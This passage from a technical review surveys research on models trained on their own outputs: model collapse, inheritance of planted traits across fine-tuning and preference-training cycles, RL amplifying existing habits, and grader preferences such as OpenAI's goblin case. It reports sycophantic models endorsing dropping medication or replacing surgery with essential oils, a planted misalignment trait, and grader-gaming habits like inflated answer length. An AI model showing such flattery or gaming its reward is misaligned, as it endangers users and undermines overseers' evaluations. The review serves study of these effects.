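*ForTIFAI* tests a setup between replacement and accumulation. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters in six stages. After each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the researchers added one new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. With the Wikipedia data, Llama's score fell between the first and last stages from 75.1% to 63.3% on a grammar test and from 58.5% to 45.7% on a commonsense test. Adding new human text in every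 round didn't prevent a decline, though six stages of fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles might have lowered these scores even if all the text had been human.

*ForTIFAI* proposes a remedy, "truncated cross-entropy", based on the observation that a model is more confident about its own text than about text it hasn't seen. During training, the method ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, here 0.9. The researchers counted a model as failing once it correctly answered fewer than 75% of questions about material it had repeatedly rewritten. Models failed between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after three with truncated cross-entropy. The paper's results section gives the improvement as 2.3 times, but its conclusion gives it as 1.7 times. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study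 in *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same method and the 2.3 figure.

The benchmark averages show a smaller benefit. For Llama, the new method was 1.9 points ahead before any synthetic text entered training and 1.7 points ahead at the end, so on this measure it made training slightly better from the start but did not slow the decline.

### Which parts of language disappear first

Perplexity and benchmark scores reveal little about what a model has lost. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measured these losses in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. The first generation was trained on 50,000 human-written passages, and each later generation on 50,000 passages generated by the one before it. Every generation started from the original base model, so changes could pass from one to the next only through the text. The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds.

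Rare constructions went first. Of 50 sentence constructions in LLaMA-2's English output, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity by the tenth generation, and the most common quarter kept 88%. The order also followed the work that a construction does:

| Type of construction | Example | Average generation in which it still kept half its diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | rhetorical question | 3.1 |
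| Pragmatic | cleft ("It was Mary who left") | 4.2 |
| Morphological | passive | 6.1 |
| Core syntax | simple transitive sentence | 8.7 |

Frequency accounts for about half of the variation in how long constructions lasted (a correlation of 0.73). The paper suggests that constructions that depend on context or a speaker's intention are also harder for a language model to maintain than those that only need correct form.

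Verbs became more regular with repeated self-training, and irregular English forms declined by 42.7%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth, when "goed" appeared. German and Turkish also became more regular. Meanwhile, LLaMA-2's active vocabulary halved, from about 28,400 words to 14,200.

The researchers also scored compositionality, which is how closely differences in meaning match differences in grammatical form, and found that it rose before it fell. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse sent a parcel to the clinic" describe the same kind of event with the same structure, so pairs like this raise the score. The score for LLaMA-2's text rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral's peaked at 0.48 and ended at 0.34.

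The paper's explanation comes from experiments on human language. Text must be easy to learn to survive repeated copying, which favours systematic patterns. It must also distinguish between meanings to be useful, but plain self-training does not reward this. At first the model expresses roughly the same range of meanings in a more orderly way. Later the range shrinks, leaving less structure to express.

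To test whether the early rise just reflects the removal of messy human sentences, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with no irregular forms. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. They treat the rise as decisive, but an increase of 0.02 is weak evidence. It is more striking that very different starting texts led to nearly the same final score, as one would expect if the chains were converging to a shared prior.

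Filtering changed the outcome only when it selected passages by their content. In one condition, the researchers discarded a random 30% of the passages in each generation. In another, the larger LLaMA-2-13B scored the passages on whether a reader could extract facts from them, whether their statements were consistent and whether their meaning survived summarising. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring 70%. Random filtering left compositionality at 0.33 in the tenth generation, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.31 without filtering. Quality filtering kept it at 0.48.

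A random filter makes the batch smaller but leaves the mix of good and bad passages the same on average. A quality filter removes some of the damage before the next model can learn it. It also adds judgements from a model outside the chain, LLaMA-2-13B, whose preferences could have shaped the result. A replication with Flan-T5-XL, from a different model family, gave almost the same score (0.47). Even with quality filtering, irregular forms fell by 15.3%, because a passage containing "wringed" can still communicate well.

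*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) predicts that, in theory, generations of multilayer linear networks can settle on a structured data set instead of degrading. The paper notes that the analysis still needs to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all language models.

### Traits planted in the first generation

A developer worried about dispositions needs a different experiment. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted a trait in a model, trained a chain of successors on its output and measured the trait in each. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They used seven traits:

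- flattery (sycophancy);
- misalignment, planted with examples of risky financial advice;
- contempt for humanity;
- hopelessness;
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky";
- a mystical, gushing style, which they call "bliss";
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the planted trait. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring.

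In the main experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous model's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas. Most traits persisted or faded, but the lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 planted examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Using more answers per cycle made the outcome more stable. With 250 or 1,000, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

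The second experiment replaced chat answers with free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text. It covered only bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism, in four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%), of which five involved bliss, five NVIDIA pessimism and two misalignment. The researchers had the judge score NVIDIA pessimism as general caution because they doubted that such a specific opinion would survive many cycles.

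These rare increases seem to be partly sampling noise. When each cycle trains on a small batch, a trait can drift to an extreme by chance. The clearest growth in the document experiment came with only 30 documents per cycle, and the trait stayed stable or declined under the same settings with 50.

Roe and colleagues also reran SFT cases in which the planted trait had amplified. When they reused the first model with the planted trait but changed the later random seeds, the trait amplified again in 43 of 170 reruns. Hopelessness amplified again in 20 of 30 reruns and luckiness in none of 20. Chance in the later cycles therefore does not fully explain the amplification, at least for hopelessness, and something about a particular starting model can make it likely.

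When the researchers retrained that first model as well, only 1 of 170 reruns amplified the trait. This figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many retrained models never acquired the trait properly and the later cycles had nothing to amplify. Planting the trait was very sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the model from the 5% threshold for showing the trait to the 40% threshold.

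When a trait grew stronger over repeated rounds, the quality of the text usually fell. One model scored almost the maximum for luck by producing little except emojis associated with it. Models whose text became more hopeless repeated apologies or phrases such as "I've tried". Roe and colleagues call this tradeoff between trait strength and text quality a natural deterrent, since a developer is unlikely to deploy a model that writes only emojis.

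Sycophancy is a worrying exception. Some amplified models gave repetitive praise and endorsed plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils, yet their writing stayed fluent on the surface. A check on fluency alone could miss these endorsements.

### Preference training and carried-over weights

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO). In each cycle, the preferred answer in every pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. This setup simulates users who consistently prefer the newest model. All the DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

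The researchers compared cycles that restarted from the initial model with cycles that kept the latest weights. They also tried carrying the weights forward in some of the other experiments, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of DPO:

| Training method | Restarting from the initial model | Carrying the weights forward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat answers | Mostly stable or fading, with occasional growth | Similar pattern, tested on hopelessness |
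| Training on documents | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No growth, tested on one model |
| DPO | Mostly no growth | Growth across many settings |

Continuing from the previous round's weights isn't enough to make a trait grow. Training a model to imitate its own documents does little to push it in any particular direction, much as an ideal Bayesian learner's beliefs don't change on average when it updates on its own output. DPO does push the model in a particular direction, because every preference pair rewards the ways the latest model differs from the initial one.

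An idealised calculation shows how carrying the weights over between cycles affects the trait's growth. For any answer, let L be the logarithm of the ratio of the latest model's probability for it to the initial model's. DPO's β setting controls how strongly training penalises movement away from the model at the start of the cycle. With unlimited pairs and training to the minimum of the loss, one cycle would multiply differences in L between answers by 1 + 1/β if the weights carried over, and by 1/β if training restarted from the initial model. At β = 0.1 these factors are 11 and 10, so in theory the trait should grow in both cases.

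Real training stopped far short of that minimum. In the main runs, each cycle made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, which changes a model only a little. These small changes add up if the weights carry over between cycles, but a restart discards them, leaving only one cycle's worth of change. This explanation also fits the one restarted configuration in which Roe and colleagues saw the trait grow. That configuration combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

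When weights carried over between rounds, luckiness and bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. GPT-4o-mini usually still rated the model's outputs as coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. The model's range of plausible next words initially widened as luckiness grew, so that growth was not simply the loss of variety found in model collapse.

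In some runs, early models had almost the same trait scores as the initial model, and the trait became obvious only in later cycles. DPO can therefore build on differences too small for a 12-question test to detect. The trait also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from two cycles earlier, so they don't have to come from the original model.

Roe and colleagues suggest that developers who keep updating a model on user preferences limit the number of successive DPO cycles. Restarting takes more resources, but it largely removed the problem in their experiments. They also recommend watching for traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity. However, their setup always marked the newest answer as preferred, whereas a human or automatic grader that disliked a trait would push the model away from it.

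### Why political bias grew in GPT-2

In an earlier experiment without preference training, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written and found that its political bias increased, as Roe and colleagues note. GPT-2 is much older and weaker than the models in the newer study, and an entirely political data set may give a political bias unusually many chances to spread.

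Another possible explanation is that Roe and colleagues planted all seven of their traits, most of which were foreign to the initial model. Before planting, hopelessness scored only about 2 in Qwen3-4B and 4.5 in Llama-3.3-70B. Restarting from the original model brings back its habits, so each successor has to relearn the trait from a limited batch of text despite those habits. If GPT-2's political bias came from pretraining, its prior and its training data would both have pushed it toward that bias.

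The verb results support this reading. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the researchers planted no preference for regular verbs, yet LLaMA-2's share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% with a restart in every generation. The share still reached 81% when they sampled at a temperature of 1, which preserves more rare forms than their usual 0.8. Simple self-training can apparently strengthen a tendency a model already has, while a planted one persists or fades. The comparison is suggestive at best, because verb endings may behave differently from political opinions, and sampling loss would remove some irregular forms anyway.

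All of these experiments are far smaller than a commercial model's training. Roe and colleagues mostly passed on a few dozen to 1,000 examples, used single questions without follow-up, and trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. The cultural evolution study used far more text per generation, but on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. A pretraining run mixes text from many models with trillions of tokens of other material, which could dilute one model's trait until it disappears.

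Distillation from a single teacher is closer to what Roe and colleagues tested, but it uses much larger data sets. Their results suggest that more data per cycle makes a trait more likely to persist, as the theory of iterated learning predicts. The researchers find it reassuring that a successor would then show a trait only as strongly as its predecessor, but stable inheritance is still a problem for a developer trying to remove the trait.

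## Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples

Plain self-training mostly preserves a planted trait or lets it fade. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a reward that favours some responses over others. But the reward can only act on responses the model actually produces, since the update is an average over sampled responses:

update ∝ average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y).

Here π(y) is the model's probability for response y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change to the weights that makes y more likely. A(y) is y's advantage over its group's average. A response the model never samples adds nothing to the update. In a group of 16 answers with only one right, the right answer's advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

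### The old model as a prior

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when RL began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference finds unlikely. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the optimal solution:

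π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof. Rewriting the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this update has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old probability as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. A response with a prior of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its reward. A strong penalty keeps the update small. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same distance from the reference model.

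Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a pet phrase, and the grader scores these responses slightly higher than the rest. Training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.07 doubles the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, so the phrase appears in about 2% of responses.

The effect of later rounds depends on which model is the reference. If every round uses the original model, the optimum doesn't change and the phrase stays at about 2% of responses. If each round uses the previous round's result, the odds of the phrase double every round, reaching 32:99 (24% of responses) after five rounds and 1,024:99 (91%) after ten. Ten of these rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a tenth of the penalty.

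Moving the reference has a benefit, though. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that with a fixed reference, or with no penalty, the best response can become extremely rare while the average reward rises. The formula describes where training should end, but gradient steps can take a very long, indirect route there.

Suppose the best answer to a question earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%. A decent answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 60%, and thousands of worthless answers earn 0 and share the remaining 30%, so the average reward is 0.58. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable score, one update changes that score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The decent answer's score rises by 0.132 and the best answer's by only 0.042, because the model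 samples the best answer less often. After the update, the average reward rises to 0.60, but the best answer's probability falls to 9.6%.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong and periodically make the latest model the new reference, as DeepSeek does. They call this a "reference reset", although it doesn't return the reference to the original model. It makes learning more efficient, but the same arrangement takes the pet phrase from 1% to 91%.

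### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer. Many researchers expected RLVR to teach models new ways of reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

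They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar tests on code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models won with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, before and after 450 steps of GRPO:

| Problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
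|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| Held out | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a Qwen model's score at every number of attempts per problem. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In their view, the pretrained prior makes good answers likely enough for RL to find, but leaves little chance of finding anything unfamiliar.

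Some later work supports this conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL can destroy coverage on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes it, attributing the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which hides any gains elsewhere. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, and the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. That is a real gain, but the base model may still have had a small chance of solving those problems.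 A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

The effect of RL also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT on the same questions, RL only sharpened the model, raising pass@1 but not pass@32, perhaps because the model had already seen the solutions.

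*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that sharpening single steps can make whole solutions reachable. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 95% lifts the chance of success to 36%. RL can train the model on the steps in shorter problems, so it never has to find the long solution by chance first. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found this kind of transfer in a number puzzle. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used solution structures they had not seen. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that RL teaches a model to combine skills in this way only if the base model already has the component skills.

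Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the sampling limit by rewarding models for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B had about a 3.5% chance of producing it at the start. With an all-or-nothing reward, it made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it, and neither did models trained to avoid it. But a reward for partial matches could teach behaviour with a negligible starting probability. Reward still acts on samples in this case, because the model samples near misses and closer matches earn a higher reward.

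The evidence therefore supports a weaker limit than the one Yue and colleagues propose. RL can take a model well beyond what the base model does in a few hundred attempts, provided that the model can get there through intermediate steps that are each within its reach and rewarded.

### How RL magnifies one habit among several

Accuracy tests reveal little about a model's style, which is closer to a disposition than accuracy is. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew what the training data contained. It included up to three sets of worked mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format: Python code written by GPT-3.5, code in a different style written by Mixtral, and ordinary prose written by Llama 3.1. The researchers then ran RL on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers.

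Within one pass through the questions, the models usually settled on a single format. In one 150-million-parameter model, GPT-3.5's format rose from 28% of answers to nearly all of them, replacing Mixtral's, which had started at 62%. This fits the reward-weighting formula, since GPT-3.5's format was more often correct. But when the researchers doubled the Mixtral data in pretraining, the model settled on Mixtral's format and accuracy suffered, even though that format was less accurate and the starting shares were similar. The 1-billion-parameter model shifted toward prose, which had been its rarest format. Initial frequency and accuracy are therefore not enough to predict which format a model will settle on.

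A stronger penalty preserved some of the prose answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The shift was also mild under expert iteration, a method that fine-tunes the original base model on the latest model's correct answers in each round. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because each round starts again from the base model, which would match the pet phrase that stays at 2%.

The models also settled on one kind of quotation mark in their code comments, a choice with no obvious effect on the answer. All three formats came from other models' writing, so RL was amplifying inherited habits that were not part of its reward.

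In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models without a useful reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Using GRPO to reward correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only a chosen set of incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little when incorrect answers were rewarded or rewards were random, and some got worse.

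Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%. Starting each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from changing a token's probability too much. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update. The limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping limits only its fall. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed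 it, the model's use of code no longer rose consistently, and accuracy went up or down by chance.

The size of the gain is less certain than the mechanism. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind compared RL with weak baselines, and that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes gains to answers that Qwen had memorised from leaked test questions. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but no reward other than correct answers added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Either way, the improvement came from something already in the weights.

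### Why on-policy training forgets less

RL also preserves much of what a model could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared dozens of RL and SFT runs, then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and coding. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with RL had forgotten less, even without an explicit penalty for diverging from the starting model.

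The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. It measures how far the trained model, π, has moved from the responses the original model, π₀, would give. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification task it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

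The image task also allowed a direct test of the explanation. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Many labellings were equally correct, so the researchers could calculate the one closest to the original network's behaviour. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches, which SFT can also reach with the right data.

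RL might reach nearby solutions because it samples from the current model or because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the science questions, sampling from the current model made the difference. An on-policy method that used only correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the distribution closest to the original that always succeeds is the original with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the right ones unchanged. If 1% of the correct answers contained a pet phrase before, 1% still do. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradient converges to the closest successful model under idealised conditions. Real networks can depart from this, as the quotation marks in *Echo Chamber* suggest.

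It is uncertain how well the measure works elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models and data sets. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from how much the model changes on the old task's prompts. The usual penalty doesn't measure that change. For example, a model could stay close to its predecessor on mathematics and still change how it talks to a distressed user.

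### Self-distillation without a checker

A model can also improve by training on its own answers with no reward. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, didn't check whether the code worked, and fine-tuned each model on the rest of its own solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt. On the hard problems, its score with five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

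Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling settings, so the model wasn't simply trained to copy itself. They adjusted the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, and usually restricted it to the most probable tokens. Fine-tuning then built these changes into the weights. They distinguish "locks", where only one token is right, from "forks", where several approaches could work. Cutting off improbable tokens removes errors at the locks but leaves several options at the forks, so the model can then vary its approach more without breaking its code. Adjusting the original model's temperature could not achieve this, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

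In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature so far that about 62% of the samples contained no usable code. Training on this near-gibberish still raised the score to 48.1%. Correct solutions therefore can't be the main source of the gain, and the researchers conclude that the model had abilities its normal sampling didn't bring out.

Other methods that use no outside feedback strengthen the model's preferences more bluntly. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) relates several of them to raising each response's probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is the reference model's log-probability, the reward-weighting formula gives the same result, with α = 1 + 1/β. At α = 4, a response that was 1.5 times as probable as its rival becomes about five times as probable.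 In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), RL was highly unstable when it rewarded 3-billion-parameter models only for responses that were likely under the base model.

### What a successor inherits

RL should leave a trait roughly unchanged if the reward neither favours nor penalises it. The trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany high-scoring answers, even if nobody meant to reward it, and clipping can further reinforce habits that are already common. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where formats are easy to count. The same update applies to flattery and deception, but these experiments did not measure either.

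RL can't reach tendencies that the model never samples, but a larger training run is likely to sample rarer ones. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would appear about five times in the 5.3 million that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while one that occurs once in a billion would have a 0.5% chance of appearing. These rates change during training, so a behaviour that is too rare to be sampled at the start may appear later.

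An auditor needs about 3,000 relevant responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a habit that occurs in one response in 1,000. Auditors usually sample far fewer. If RL then doubled the habit's odds ten times, it would appear in about half of relevant responses.

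## How a grader's preference enters the training data

Developers usually reward a verbal habit by accident, because a grader built for some other purpose slightly favours it. The grader may be a reward model, another language model or a user clicking on the answer they like best. The outputs it favours then make up a larger share of the data kept to train the next model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people select the training data. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures per prompt and enlarge their favourite, and the public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. The paper proves that if each new model trains only on such picks, the average reward rises to the highest level available in the first model's output, and differences in reward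 disappear. When users choose from very many candidates, t rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of RL with a penalty of β = 1/t, even though nobody calculates a reward.

A slight preference among graders can make a rare phrase common over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a particular phrase, and users pick such a response 55% of the time over an equally good one without it. If users choose between two responses and each new model learns their choices perfectly, the share rises to 1.1% after one round and to half of all responses after about 48. If users choose among four responses, the share reaches half after about 31 rounds.

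Adding human text limits the phrase's spread, but much less once human text falls below roughly 9% of each round's data, because selection then increases the phrase faster than human text dilutes it. If the phrase also appears in 1% of human text and users choose between two responses, it settles at about 6% with 10% human text and at about 48% with 5%.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in a commercial model. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

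The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them mostly in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Part of the reason was the personality's instructions, which told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. But mentions had also been rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

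To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited data sets, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, with goblins as a side effect, but the words would spread either way.

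OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. During training, however, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The company also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.) It proposed a feedback loop with five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

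| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | Known, since OpenAI designed the reward |
| Some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words | Measured in the reward audit |
| The words become more common in rollouts | Measured, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Rollouts enter the SFT data | Partly shown, since the words were in GPT-5.5's SFT data |
| SFT strengthens the habit | Inferred |

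The spread from Nerdy to ordinary responses is also an inference. The parallel rise fits it well, but a second reward that favoured the same words everywhere would produce the same pattern. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would show whether that reward caused the spread. A similar comparison with and without the creature examples would test the SFT step.

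OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex as a stopgap: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. A word filter suits a trait that consists of particular words but is much less reliable for other traits.

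### Models that grade models

OpenAI knew that it was rewarding nerdiness, but graders can also have preferences that nobody designed, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already has its own prior. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer. Earlier work had found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

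The wider study also found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The difference already existed in the pretrained models' word probabilities. It reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, so the human preferences in the data had not overwritten it.

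*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a method from Anthropic, let a language model supply preference labels directly. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. The AI-feedback step works as follows:

1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt, typically one meant to provoke harmful output.
2. A feedback model reads the conversation, the two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which response is less harmful.
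3. The feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, so a label can be 70/30 instead of all or nothing.
4. A preference model learns from these labels and then provides the reward for RL.

The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With too much RL, the assistant could become overly harsh, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The boilerplate is probably an early example of the same problem as the goblins, where a kindly tone earned reward and the model came to overuse one stock expression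 of it.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write responses, grade them and train on the result. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO, and the next round continued from the updated weights. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, planted traits grew most reliably when models were trained with DPO and kept their updated weights between rounds.

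After two rounds of DPO, the model's third version had a win rate of 20.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 9.9%, with GPT-4 as the judge. As a grader, it agreed with human rankings of response pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But its answers also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues note that length correlates with estimated quality, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect a preference for long answers that each round of training reinforced. They called their results preliminary and had not tested the models' safety.

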